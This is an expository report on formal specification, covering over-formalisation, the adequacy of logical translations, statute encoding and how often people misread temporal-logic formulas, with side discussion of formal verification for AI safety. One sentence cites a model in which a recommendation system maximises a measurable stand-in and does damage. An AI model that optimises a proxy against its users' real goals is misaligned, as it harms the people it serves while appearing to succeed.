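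For an electricity grid, engineers could define a harmful outcome as a blackout that affects a certain number of homes for a certain time. People might argue about the numbers, but once they have chosen them, the remaining doubts are about the model of the grid. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* raises a much harder case, asking how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology, or build a sound model of the people it talks to. Better psychology might improve the model, but even a perfect one wouldn't determine where persuasion ends and exploitation begins. People would still have to decide that before anyone could prove that a system doesn't exploit people.

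## When is seeking a formal specification a mistake?

An online shop tells customers: "You can return unused items within 30 days for a refund. We may make exceptions." The owner wants a program to handle returns and considers asking for a formal specification of the whole policy. A programmer could specify parts of the policy in an afternoon. But the owner hasn't decided when the 30 days begin, nobody can say exactly what counts as "unused", and the shop allows exceptions because it can't list them in advance.

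Over-formalisation means seeking a formal specification where it takes more effort than it is worth, or where it replaces the real task with a falsely precise version of it. One form is formalising before people have decided what they want. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days but has not decided when that period starts. If the programmer counts from payment because the database happens to record that date, a customer whose parcel takes five weeks to arrive can never return it, although nobody at the shop chose that rule.

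A specification can also be longer or harder to read than the thing it specifies. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* claims this is often true of messy real-world applications, but gives no measurements. A specification as complicated as the program will probably contain about as many mistakes. A proof that the two agree would still catch a mistake that occurs in only one, but it wouldn't help an owner who can read neither.

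Seeking a formal specification can be a mistake when it replaces the task with a measurable stand-in. "The tags are still attached" is easier to check than "unused", but it accepts a dress worn to a party with the tags tucked in and rejects an unworn one whose tags fell off in the post. A stand-in does more damage when a system maximises it, as the recommendation service does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

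People can also draw unearned assurance from a proof. If somebody proved that the refund program never divides by zero, the shop could truthfully advertise "formally verified refunds", and customers would be no more likely to get their money back. Specialists make this mistake too. Lahiri describes a contract that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the items two lists share. It forbids repeats and requires, for every item `x`:

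`x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))`

Expert reviewers labelled the contract "strong", but it uses a one-way implication (`==>`), so an empty result satisfies it even when the lists have items in common. A valid proof that a program met this contract would therefore have been almost useless. Replacing `==>` with `<==>` fixes the contract.

### The costs of being explicit

In *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999), Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall argued that many unexpected difficulties with interactive software arose because users were often unwilling or unable to make the structure, content or procedures of their work explicit. Users rejected or worked around systems that required it.

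A shop's returns desk can illustrate the drawbacks of formal specification. Suppose staff must choose a category for every return before they can write anything about it. Choosing takes mental effort that they could have spent on the customer. Experienced clerks may see that a coat has been worn without being able to explain how they know, and no category captures this tacit knowledge. The categories may also be premature if the shop drew them up before it had handled many returns. The right categories also vary with the situation, since warehouse staff need to know whether they can resell the coat, while the accountant needs to know who pays the postage. Staff who find the categories a nuisance may choose "other" every time, leaving the shop with records that look exact but contain little information.

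Shipman and Marshall recommend formalising step by step. People start with free text, and they or the software add structure later, when it becomes useful. Anagora's *Incremental formalization can mitigate risks of formalism in interactive systems* gives two examples. The to-do app Todoist recognises the word "today" and adds a date to the task, and Gmail can pick out the details of an event when someone creates a calendar entry from an email. Formalising gradually spreads the mental effort more evenly over the task and moves most of it away from the beginning, when people are still exploring. Shipman and Marshall also want designers and users to reach a shared understanding of the work a formalism is meant to support. They still think computers need some formalisms.

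They draw on their experience building such systems and working with users, not on a controlled comparison. The remedy suits some tasks better than others. Someone who sees a wrong date in a to-do list can quickly correct it, but a program that reads network messages has to accept or reject each one immediately, with nobody there to correct mistakes.

DevelopSense's *Premature Formalization* (2022) makes a similar complaint about software testing, arguing that most of it shouldn't be too formal "unless you want to miss lots of bugs". It defines formal testing as operating a product in specific ways to get specific evidence for a claim about its quality, and accepts that this makes sense for the automated checks that developers run while they write code. A tester who follows a fixed script for the returns page will confirm that the refund button works, but may never think to press it twice.

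### Two traps in research

Researchers can over-formalise an idea as well as a request. Some work on AI alignment, called deconfusion, clarifies confusing concepts, such as what it means for a system to be goal-directed. In *Deconfusion*, Demski quotes a definition under which this work lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Adam Shimi, who came to this work from theoretical computer science, has described two traps that he often falls into.

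He calls the first trap "obsessive formalisation". A researcher tired of vague discussion rushes to an improvised mathematical definition and studies that. Proving things about it feels like progress, so the researcher doesn't check carefully whether it fits the original idea. The second trap is to judge the definition by the standards of pure mathematics. Mathematicians prize elegance and generality, but an elegant definition that loses a crucial detail of the concept doesn't serve its purpose. Most useful definitions in this field need only fairly basic mathematics.

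Shimi's remedies include staying informal for a while, collecting clear examples and counterexamples, building several conflicting toy models, and starting from one practical use of the concept. He also recommends assuming a definition is wrong and looking for where it fails. With his own definition of goal-directedness, he looked for cases where it barely distinguished a goal from its opposite. The same check would have exposed the problem with Young's proposed measure of alignment, which gives a perfect score to a specification of harm that is always wrong.

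A judge can understand "reasonable care" well enough to decide cases without being able to write a formula for it, so difficulty in formalising a concept isn't always a sign of confusion. It may be one when the concept has to go into a program. Shimi limits his advice to people who already lean towards mathematics, and he thinks many researchers from philosophy and the social sciences should build more formal models.

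### When ordinary language is cheaper

Even if people know exactly what they want, a formal language may be an inefficient way to express it. In *Position*, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) argue that people need both ordinary and formal languages, and they prove a theorem about where each is more efficient.

In their model, a user pictures an output $Y$, such as a particular image, but would usually accept others. The task specificity, $\sigma$, is the least information about $Y$ that the result must carry to be acceptable almost every time. If all outputs are equally likely, it is

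$$\sigma = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outputs}}{\text{number of acceptable outputs}}$$

A request for any poem has low specificity, while a request to reproduce one exact image has the maximum, which is the entropy $H(Y)$.

A description in ordinary language has to convey $\sigma$ bits. It also pays a penalty, $\Delta$, which Wagner and colleagues call the translation gap, because ordinary language has to serve for every subject and so fits any particular one imperfectly. A formal language, in their model, spells out the whole of $Y$ however little the user cares about the details, plus some redundancy $R$:

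$$L_{\text{ordinary}} \ge \sigma + \Delta \qquad\qquad L_{\text{formal}} = H(Y) + R$$

The two are equal at the threshold $\sigma^* = H(Y) + R - \Delta$, and ordinary language can be shorter only below it.

Suppose a designer could draw 1,024 equally likely logos, so that $H(Y)$ is 10 bits, and let the translation gap be 3 bits and the redundancy 1 bit. The threshold is then 8 bits:

| Acceptable logos | Specificity | Ordinary language, at least | Formal language |
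|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 bits | 5 bits | 11 bits |
| 4 | 8 bits | 11 bits | 11 bits |
| 1 | 10 bits | 13 bits | 11 bits |

The client can describe the loosest task briefly in ordinary language because the designer can make most of the choices. When only one logo will do, the client has to describe everything, and a language made for drawing is more compact than ordinary language.

The theorem assumes that the first attempt succeeds, that the formal language has less redundancy than the translation gap, and that shorter texts are more efficient. The proof also counts the full translation gap for every task, even one where any output is acceptable and the client needn't say anything. So the exact threshold is doubtful, although the conclusion for the strictest tasks doesn't depend on counting the gap this way.

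A bigger limitation, for anyone deciding whether to write a specification, is that Wagner and colleagues treat the output itself, such as a program's code or an image's pixels, as the formal text. A formal specification can be much looser. The short formula `G English ∨ G French`, for example, leaves the hotel robot's language open. The theorem therefore compares asking for a program with writing the program, and doesn't show that a loose task is better described in English than in a loose formal rule.

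Shorter specifications are not necessarily better, either. In computation tree logic, `AG EF start` is much shorter than "always be able to return to the start", but most people can understand only the English. Extra words can also prevent mistakes, as in Wagner and colleagues' example "a cat, not a dog". The Princeton textbook's second definition of "sorted" made its specification longer but safer.

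One of their own illustrations suggests that the effort of producing a description matters more than its length. A text in a 32-character alphabet would need at least 300,000 characters, about as many as a novel, to pick out one arbitrary colour image of 250 by 250 pixels. The uncompressed image contains the same 1.5 million bits, but people prefer it because a camera can record it in an instant.

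Wagner and colleagues accept that the effort of learning a formal language might raise the threshold. They say it shouldn't eliminate the crossover, but their formula doesn't guarantee that. In the logo example, if the effort of using the formal language is equivalent to three more bits, the threshold rises to 11, and no task has a specificity above 10. For someone who can't draw or program, ordinary language may always take less effort.

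They also cite a study in which users of the image generator Midjourney wrote longer and more complex prompts over repeated attempts. This fits the prediction that stricter tasks need longer descriptions, though the study didn't measure whether drawing the picture would have been easier. They advise mixing the languages, since one part of a task can be strict while another is loose.

### Choosing a degree of formality

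Lahiri arranges program specifications along a range that starts with tests, followed by contracts that the program checks as it runs, and then contracts that a verifier can prove for all inputs. The range ends with small special-purpose languages in which the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate a correct program from it. 3DGen, a system of this last kind, turned the prose standards for 20 network formats into formal definitions and generated verified parsers from them.

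Lahiri advises starting with a few tests where misunderstanding is most likely and adding formality as the need for reliability grows. A project can use several degrees of formality at once, as the returns policy must.

One part of it deserves a strict rule for every order:

$$\text{refunds already made} + \text{new refund} \le \text{amount paid}$$

The rule is short, breaking it costs money, and the owner can understand it. A program can check it before each payment, and a verifier could later prove that the program never breaks it.

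A few examples are a better way to settle how refunds should handle discounts. Suppose the shop sells mugs for £10 each, or three for the price of two, and a customer who paid £20 for three returns one. The refund could be £10, the price on the label; £6.67, a third of what the customer paid; or nothing, since the two remaining mugs would have cost £20 anyway. All three refunds are within the cap. This case is worth asking about because plausible programs would give different refunds, and the owner can probably choose among them even if she would struggle to state a general rule about discounts. The 30-day limit needs a decision about when it starts, and then a test or two, such as whether 31 March is too late to return a parcel that arrived on 1 March.

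A person should decide whether a dress is unused, because a person can look at it. A person should also decide on exceptions, such as a customer who spent the month in hospital. Wagner and colleagues call this delegation. Someone trusts another person's judgement about details without having worked out their own preferences, but would still find some choices unacceptable. A formal rule can control such a decision without defining what it should be. The program can require a named member of staff to approve every exception and apply the cap to exceptions too. If staff keep approving the same kind of exception, the owner can make it a rule.

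### What writing a specification reveals

Some wishes become settled only because somebody tries to write them down exactly. In the mug example, suppose the owner decides to refund £6.67 per mug. A customer who returns the three mugs on three different days would get £20.01, a penny more than they paid, so the cap forbids the last refund. The owner now has to decide what happens to the penny. Finding this problem took neither a proof nor a program.

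Writing a precise description can be worthwhile even if nobody proves anything afterwards. Wayne treats formal specification and formal verification as separate fields. The Galois team found the ambiguity about image properties in PDF just by writing a definition. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, whom Wagner and colleagues quote, called formal texts "an amazingly effective tool for ruling out all sorts of nonsense".

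Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models for large Java projects caught one in eight of the known bugs in a standard collection, including some that an established tool had missed. A computer could check these assertions by running the code, so nobody had to prove them. The figure doesn't measure how often such postconditions would reject correct code.

People therefore don't always need to settle what they want before drafting a formal specification. A draft can help if the questions it raises go back to someone who can answer them. The programmer's mistake was deciding to count the 30 days from payment without telling the owner that there was a choice to make.

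### Checking properties directly

Developers can often test general rules without first specifying everything a program does. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes four levels. Properties are things that should always or never be true, a specification describes what the system does, an implementation does it, and reality lies underneath. Each gap between levels creates difficulty. Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, a Python testing library that he estimates a million developers use. It tests the implementation directly against properties, without a specification in between.

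A programmer using the library writes a property, such as "refunds never exceed the amount paid", and describes the permitted inputs. The library then generates many random orders and returns and looks for one that breaks the property, so the programmer doesn't have to write down the correct refund for every order. Another useful property is that returning two mugs together gives the same refund as returning them one after the other. Under the one-third rule, the refund is £13.33 if the mugs are returned together and £13.34 if they are returned separately, so this test would also find the rounding problem.

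In this report's terms, a property is still a formal specification, but a partial one, and like other specifications it can be too weak. Imperial College London recommends property-based testing, and its sample property for a sorting function checks only that the output is in order, so the empty list passes again, whatever the input.

Random inputs also miss rare cases. A fault that appears only for one particular 20-digit order number would almost certainly go undetected in thousands of random tests, and an attacker who knew about it could trigger it every time. Defenders of proof therefore argue that a proof can cover every attack of a specified kind, while a test can only find particular failures. Still, a test of one state can reveal something about others, as *Testing v. informal reasoning* argues. For instance, when researchers simplify an input that made a compiler fail, they often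 find several more bugs nearby.

Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification as part of a portfolio, but he thinks people overclaim about what it can do for AI safety, for three reasons. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A proof about AI in the physical world depends on an accurate world model, so he would rather people studied specific threats directly. And although he welcomes AI that writes verified software, he doesn't think such software can replace AI systems. Hand-designed programs will perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and a user can turn an AI tool into an agent with a simple loop that prompts it for the next action and carries it out.

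The objection about parameters is strong against any plan to prove properties of a whole network. It matters less for the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, because a verifier can check each output without analyzing the network that produced it. The objection about the world model does apply to their proposal. Its defenders suggest using cautious models, but this answers the objection only where such models are both accurate and useful.

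Defenders also think critics set the wrong standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* concedes that people may prove the wrong property and that a proof depends on many assumptions, including that the operating system and hardware work. It presents verification as a way to raise assurance step by step, within a repeated engineering process, rather than to make software perfect. Verification also doesn't always require much labour. *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods* points out that people usually rely on automatic tools such as type checkers and solvers, and write full proofs only when they work in a proof assistant. Hypothesis itself can use a solver to verify some Python programs.

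Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* notes that drones today come with no proof that they can't crash or cause harm. He argues that such proofs would be so valuable that several examples should come to mind if they were remotely practical. An unmanned helicopter has flown with the seL4 microkernel, but the proof covered the microkernel and not the flight, so it isn't a counterexample. The helicopter did withstand a staged attack, which is the kind of improvement defenders of step-by-step assurance have in mind.

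## What makes one logical translation better than another?

A sentence usually has several possible translations into logic. According to Baumgartner and Lampert's *Adequate formalization* (2008), most introductions to logic give a handful of examples and treat translation as an art. A few philosophers have tried to state criteria for a good translation. They mostly care about arguments, so they ask whether a formula preserves what the sentence implies and what implies it.

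### Three translations of one argument

A favourite test case is an argument traditionally attributed to the logician Augustus De Morgan: every horse is an animal, so every head of a horse is a head of an animal. The argument is plainly valid, but not every translation shows it. *Logical Forms* (Brun, 2023) describes several translations.

The crudest translation uses a letter for each whole sentence, so De Morgan's argument becomes "$p$, therefore $q$". Every argument with one premise has this form, including invalid ones such as "every horse is an animal, therefore every animal is a horse", so the translation can't show that De Morgan's argument is valid.

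A finer translation uses simple predicates, which are expressions such as "is a horse" that are true or false of a thing. With $\forall$ for "every" and $\rightarrow$ for "if … then", the premise and conclusion are:

$$\forall x\,(\text{Horse}(x) \rightarrow \text{Animal}(x))$$

$$\forall x\,(\text{HorseHead}(x) \rightarrow \text{AnimalHead}(x))$$

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because HorseHead is a single symbol and its spelling doesn't connect it to Horse. The argument has the same logical form as "every horse is an animal, so every table is a chair".

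The third translation keeps the premise but analyses the conclusion with a relation, "$x$ is the head of $y$". With $\exists$ for "there is" and $\wedge$ for "and", it is:

$$\forall x\,\big(\exists y\,(\text{Horse}(y) \wedge \text{HeadOf}(x,y)) \rightarrow \exists y\,(\text{Animal}(y) \wedge \text{HeadOf}(x,y))\big)$$

The conclusion now follows. If $x$ is the head of some horse $y$, then $y$ is an animal by the premise, so $x$ is the head of an animal.

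The coarser translations still capture some arguments. Sentence letters are enough to show that if De Morgan's conclusion is true, and its truth implies that a museum label is correct, then the label is correct. Simple predicates are also enough to show that, if his conclusion is true, this particular head of a horse is a head of an animal. Only the translation with the relation captures De Morgan's own argument.

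Brun explains why one translation that shows an argument to be valid outweighs two that fail to. The translation with the relation keeps all the structure of the one with simple predicates and adds more, so an argument that is valid in a coarse translation stays valid in a finer one. An argument that fails in a coarse translation may still be valid, because it may depend on structure that the translation leaves out. One adequate translation is therefore enough to show that an argument is valid, but showing that it is invalid requires every adequate translation to fail.

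### Reliability and ambition

Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda argued in *Criteria for logical formalization* (2013) that a translation should be judged by the inferences it supports. *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization* (Reinmuth, 2020) quotes a later version of their two main criteria. A formula is reliable if it never makes an intuitively bad argument valid, whether the formula is a premise or the conclusion. One formula is more ambitious than another if it makes more of the intuitively good arguments valid.

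A sentence letter is reliable but unambitious. The opposite failure is harder to spot. Reinmuth discusses another translation of De Morgan's conclusion:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big((\text{Horse}(y) \wedge \text{HeadOf}(x,y)) \rightarrow (\text{Animal}(y) \wedge \text{HeadOf}(x,y))\big)$$

This translation also makes the argument valid, and it looks simpler. But it uses the same $y$ for the horse and the animal, so it is equivalent to "every horse that has a head is an animal that has a head". That seems harmless because horses are animals and no two creatures share a head. But applied to "every owner of a horse is an owner of a saddle", the same pattern absurdly implies that every horse with an owner is a saddle.

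The saddle example counts against the formula about heads only if we assume that similar sentences should have similar translations. Brun assumes this when he rejects an equivalent formula, but Reinmuth points out that it isn't a strict rule by Brun's own standards.

Reliability can expose a formula that is too weak as well as one that is too strong. A formula that is too strong implies too much when it is a premise, as with the saddles, while one that is too weak follows too easily when it is the conclusion. Suppose somebody translates the sentence about owners as "if anyone owns a horse, someone owns a saddle". This formula follows from the fact that Ann, who has no horse, owns a saddle, but the original sentence does not.

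Nobody can check every argument, because every formula implies infinitely many others. Peregrin and Svoboda therefore recommend checking as large and varied a sample as possible. Like a set of software tests, a sample can expose a bad translation but can't prove that a translation is good.

### Comparing truth conditions

Baumgartner and Lampert judge a translation by comparing the conditions under which the sentence and its formula are true, and they apply this test more strictly than most philosophers. For example, most people would translate "Cameron is a mother or Cameron is a woman" as $p \vee q$ ("$p$ or $q$"). In logic, $p$ and $q$ can have four combinations of truth values. In one of them, Cameron is a mother but not a woman, which they take to be impossible, so nobody can say whether the sentence would be true in that case.

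Other philosophers simply ignore such combinations. Baumgartner and Lampert object that this changes what the logical symbols mean. If one could also ignore the case where both letters are false, for example, $p \vee q$ would become true in every remaining case, and therefore a logical truth. They instead require building blocks that are independent of each other. If $r$ means "Cameron has a child" and $q$ means "Cameron is a woman", the sentence becomes

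$$(r \wedge q) \vee q$$

All four combinations are now possible. The formula is also equivalent to $q$ alone, which shows that the part about being a mother adds nothing.

This strict standard prevents a translator from making an argument formally valid by adding its conclusion to a premise. Brun considers the argument "Alf is a bachelor, so Alf is not a carrot". Since no bachelor is a carrot, a translator could render the premise as "Alf is a bachelor and not a carrot" without changing when it is true. The argument would then be formally valid, but the translation fails Baumgartner and Lampert's criterion because "is a bachelor" and "is a carrot" are not independent.

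The disadvantage is that the translator has to find a suitable definition for every connected term. Analysing "mother" as "woman who has a child", for instance, doesn't settle the surrogacy cases that make the word open-textured. Colours are a standard objection, because a spot can't be both red and green all over, but it is hard to break "red" and "green" into independent parts. Baumgartner and Lampert reply that somebody may find a suitable analysis, and that if nobody can, first-order logic is the wrong language for such sentences. They accept that, by their criterion, far fewer sentences are easy to translate than people usually suppose.

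Truth conditions and inferences cannot distinguish between logically equivalent formulas. "Not all martians are green" and "some martians are not green" are true in the same situations, so one formula could serve for both. But then a proof that the sentences are equivalent would show only that a formula is equivalent to itself. Peregrin and Svoboda therefore add two tie-breakers. Transparency favours formulas whose structure resembles the sentence's grammar, and parsimony favours simpler ones. Baumgartner and Lampert also use similarity to choose among equivalent formulas.

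Such rules can't be strict. "Men are mortal" contains no "if", but its standard translation does. The criteria can also conflict, and *Traits essentiels d'une formalisation adéquate* (2020) concludes that no translation can satisfy all of them perfectly. For De Morgan's conclusion, for example, the formula with simple predicates is shorter and closer to the English, but the one with the relation captures more arguments.

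### Judging arguments with logic

All these criteria rely on people's informal judgements. To decide whether a formula is reliable, one must already know which arguments are bad. But people often turn to logic to find out whether an argument is good. If they must decide that the argument is valid before accepting a translation, a formal proof of its validity can't settle the question.

Baumgartner and Lampert accept this consequence. They think logic makes the structure of informal reasoning explicit but can't correct the reasoning, so whenever a formula conflicts with an informal judgement, the formula is wrong. They even conclude that there are no informal fallacies, only inadequate translations of what people meant.

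That is hard to believe. Suppose someone reasons that if it rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it rained. They may be relying on an unstated premise, such as that nothing else could have wet the street, or they may have made a mistake. One could show them an argument of the same form: if Fido is a horse, Fido is an animal, and Fido is an animal, so Fido is a horse. Many people would then withdraw the argument about rain. The formula helps correct them by connecting a case they were unsure about with one they judge confidently.

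Brun, Peregrin and Svoboda describe this process as a search for reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. The translator starts with some translations and some judgements about arguments, and tests them against each other. When they conflict, the translator revises whichever is easier to give up, and continues until they fit together. *A Wide-Reflective-Equilibrium Conception of Reconstructive Formalization* (2014) also takes into account what the translator knows about the text's author. If the person talking about rain is a street cleaner who knows that nobody has washed the road, the unstated premise becomes more plausible.

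Baumgartner and Lampert object that criteria which people may set aside are merely rules of thumb. This is fair, but a rule of thumb can still exclude a translation, since nobody will accept that horses are saddles just to keep a formula. In *Reflective Equilibrium on the Fringe*, Dicher (2020) objects more broadly that the method is too weak to guide logicians, because theoretical considerations dominate their work. This objection applies more strongly to choosing a logic than to translating a request, where people's judgements about particular cases matter more.

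### More than one adequate translation

If a good translation is one that fits our other translations and judgements, we have no reason to expect only one. Brun accepts a range of translations for a single sentence. "Jerry is faster than Tom" can be translated as a single letter, a predicate applied to Jerry, or a relation between Jerry and Tom. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine's advice to reveal only as much structure as the task requires. In *Establishing Logical Forms* (2023), Peregrin and Svoboda similarly think that a logical form shows a sentence's place among the inferences in a text, and that it depends on what the analysis is for. They deny that it is hidden in the sentence, to be discovered there.

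This doesn't make every translation acceptable. Brun requires any two adequate translations of an unambiguous sentence to be equivalent, unless one is a refinement of the other or both have a common refinement. By this rule, De Morgan's conclusion can't be translated both with the relation and as "every horse that has a head is an animal that has a head". The rule doesn't determine which translation to reject, so one still needs examples like the saddles.

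### Computing the criteria

Testing translations by hand is slow, because a change to one formula can affect every argument that uses it. In *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) use automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs. They translate all the sentences of an argument and have a prover check whether the argument is valid. They also check whether the argument plays its intended role in a debate, such as supporting or attacking another argument. If a translation fails, they revise it and try again.

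Connections between terms go into separate axioms, which Carnap called meaning postulates. If "Every mother is a woman" were an axiom, the translator wouldn't have to define "mother" or hide the connection inside another formula. Anyone who disagrees can see the axiom and reject it.

In a case study of a philosophical argument for the existence of God, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report that provers cut the time needed to test a translation's validity by several orders of magnitude. This makes it practical to try many more candidate translations. But people still have to decide which arguments ought to be valid, because a prover would accept the argument about Alf and the carrot once the premise included the conclusion. In a later paper, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller argue that a highly automated version of this process is feasible, but they don't present a working one.

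Fuenmayor and Benzmüller concede that a machine cannot check a formal theory directly against people's unspoken understanding, but it can derive the theory's consequences for people to judge. In one of their examples, a theory about pets contains the sentence "Nemo lives in the bucket" but doesn't require fish to live in water. The theory is too weak because it allows an interpretation in which Nemo is a fish and the "bucket" is a dry cage.

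They consider it worse for a theory to be too strong than too weak, because someone who reasons from a theory that is too strong can reach conclusions that don't follow. But being too weak is the more dangerous error for a specification that only blocks outputs, like the DNA synthesiser's approved list.

### Looking at consequences

Suppose an office manager says that a member of staff must escort every visitor. With $v$ for visitors and $s$ for staff, a programmer might write either of these:

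$$\forall v\,\exists s\;\text{Escorts}(s,v) \qquad\qquad \exists s\,\forall v\;\text{Escorts}(s,v)$$

The two formulas contain the same symbols, and the one on the right follows the word order of the request more closely. But it requires one member of staff to escort every visitor, so it rules out Ann escorting one visitor and Bob escorting another, with neither escorting both. The formula on the left allows this. A third formula, $\neg\exists v\,\forall s\,\neg\text{Escorts}(s,v)$, where $\neg$ means "not", looks quite different but is equivalent to the one on the left.

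The manager doesn't need to read any of them. The programmer can ask her whether Ann and Bob may each take a visitor, whether Ann may take forty at once, and whether a visitor may wait alone in the lobby. If forty is too many, the formula needs a limit. If she had assumed waiting alone was fine, she can add an exception or decide she prefers the strict rule.

This process resembles reflective equilibrium, since either the formula or the manager's judgement may change. But the circularity that troubles logicians matters much less here. Logicians want to know whether an argument is valid regardless of what anyone thinks, whereas the programmer is trying to find out what the manager wants. Her answers are the right standard, although they cover only the cases somebody asks about. The most useful cases to ask about are those where the candidate formulas disagree, such as the refund for a discounted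 mug.

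## How reliably do people write and read formal specifications?

The office manager could settle the visitor rule without reading a formula only because a programmer had written the candidates correctly and understood how they differed. But experiments suggest that people often write formulas that don't mean what they intended, and that they tend to approve a rule when checking one someone else wrote.

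### Translating statutes

Law is a useful test of writing because people have translated statutes into formal rules by hand for about forty years, and courts provide an independent view of what the text means. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published a translation of much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program, a set of if–then rules from which a computer derives conclusions. Simplified, one of the rules is:

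`X is a British citizen if X was born in the UK after the Act began and a parent of X was then a British citizen or settled in the UK`

The Act suited the experiment because it consists largely of definitions and was too new for courts to have interpreted much of it. But some of its phrases are hard to translate. For example, the Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK has a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A logic program typically treats a claim as not shown if it can't derive the claim from the facts it has, whereas a court would ask who had to produce the evidence and how convincing it was. Such a program also can't work out whether an applicant for naturalisation has the "good character" the Act requires, so a person has to supply the answer.

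Critics, including the legal scholar Philip Leith, objected that programs like this treat a statute's meaning as already clear when lawyers and judges may still be arguing about it. Hart's open texture is one source of those arguments. The objection is strong for "good character" and weaker for rules that depend on a birthplace and a date.

A bad translation can do a lot of harm before a court corrects it. Australia's "robodebt" system estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, although their payments depended on what they actually earned each fortnight. The government demanded repayment of hundreds of thousands of debts that people didn't owe, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

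In late 2020, an Australian research team tested how consistently trained people translate the same law into formal logic. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on such translations, independently encoded four sections of the Copyright Act that let people use protected works for purposes like research and parody. The logic they used was designed to express obligations, permissions and exceptions. Each assistant first named the basic statements, such as "the work is for research", and then combined them into rules. In the second week, the assistants spent two hours agreeing on key terms before separately encoding three other sections.

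For each pair of coders, the researchers divided the number of terms or rules the two had in common by the average number they had written. They did this before and after correcting things like capital letters, tenses and badly structured rules in the files.

| Average agreement between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
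| Terms, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

These figures understate how far the coders agreed about the law, because a program compared the text of the files and counted two rules with the same meaning as different if the coders had written them differently. One coder handled the phrase "other than a computer program" by putting "not" into a single rule, while another wrote a general rule and a separate exception. Both versions are technically sound. The coders also differed in how finely they split the text. One used a single term for "research or study", while another used separate terms. An Australian court has considered research and study separately, but the choice may not affect whether the exception applies, because either purpose is enough.

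Other differences did affect the meaning. The Act says that a decision-maker "shall" have regard to five matters when judging whether a use is fair. Two coders encoded these as obligations, but the third encoded them as plain statements, so a program based on the third version couldn't detect that someone who ignored them had broken a duty.

The meeting probably helped, but the coders translated different sections each week, and the sample was only three people, who already knew each other's habits. As with the matching definitions of computability, agreement between the coders doesn't prove that their translations are accurate. A more informative comparison would run the same hypothetical disputes through all three versions and count how often the verdicts differed.

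Catala, a programming language published in 2021 by Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko, takes collaboration further. Lawyers and programmers read a statute together and write the code for each passage directly beneath it. The language lets them state a general rule and add exceptions later, as statutes do. Benefit and tax rules suit this method because much of their text describes a calculation. When the team translated the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official program. That is impressive, but we can't tell from one bug how many mistakes the pairs made themselves.

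### Writing temporal logic

Legal translators rarely have an answer key. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied sentences that do have one. The project began after two of them watched a roboticist introduce linear temporal logic at a research talk and make a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The logic describes a sequence of states, one after another, and adds only a few symbols to ordinary logic:

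- `G x`: x holds now and in every later state.
- `F x`: x holds now or in some later state.
- `X x`: x holds in the next state.
- `x U y`: y holds now or later, and x holds in every state before that.

Participants had to translate short English sentences about coloured lights or a toy locomotive into the logic, and short formulas into English. The students had attended several lectures on the logic. The participating researchers already knew it, and most worked in formal methods.

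| Group | Wrong when writing formulas | Wrong when reading formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

One task was to write a formula for a red light that comes on in a single state, which may or may not be the first. A typical wrong answer was:

`F (Red ∧ X G ¬Red)`

This means that at some point the red light is on and never comes on again. It sounds right if one imagines that `F` picks out the first time the light comes on, but `F` can pick out any time. If the light goes on, off, on and then off for good, the formula is true because of the second flash. The specification is therefore too weak. A correct version requires the light to be off until its only flash:

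`¬Red U (Red ∧ X G ¬Red)`

At least two formal-methods researchers and 15 students made this mistake, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

The most common writing error was leaving out `G`. Someone translating "whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next state" might write `Red → X ¬Red`, which restricts only the first two states. When reading, people made the corresponding mistake of assuming that a formula without `G` applied all the time. This is understandable, because a sign that reads "if the alarm sounds, leave the building" applies every time the alarm sounds.

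Many people also misread `U`. `Red U Blue` requires the blue light to come on eventually, but about half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 showed signs of thinking that red could stay on forever without blue coming on. Suppose an engineer with this misconception wants a pump to run until somebody presses a stop button, and writes `Pump U Stop`. The formula is too strong because it requires somebody to press the button eventually, whereas the engineer is happy for the pump to run forever if nobody does. No pump controller can guarantee that the formula will hold, because a controller can't make a person press a button.

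Some of the errors came from ambiguous English. Eighteen of the 2021 students' wrong formulas were correct under a reasonable reading that the researchers hadn't intended. For instance, "Blue will turn on" may or may not allow the blue light to be on already. The participants also lacked software to show them what their formulas allowed, which many engineers would have. But the sentences were much simpler than most real requirements, and software that takes the formula as its standard won't detect that the formula is wrong.

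### Checking somebody else's rule

Someone who can paraphrase a formula may still not see everything it permits. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could see everything permitted by formulas in signal temporal logic, which can express measurements and time limits. For example, `F[0,30] (distance to flag = 0)` means that an agent reaches the flag within 30 time steps.

The 62 participants saw maps from a simple game of capture the flag, in which a blue agent had to reach a flag and bring it home without being caught by red agents that never moved. Each map came with a rule restricting the blue agent's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could obey the rule at all.

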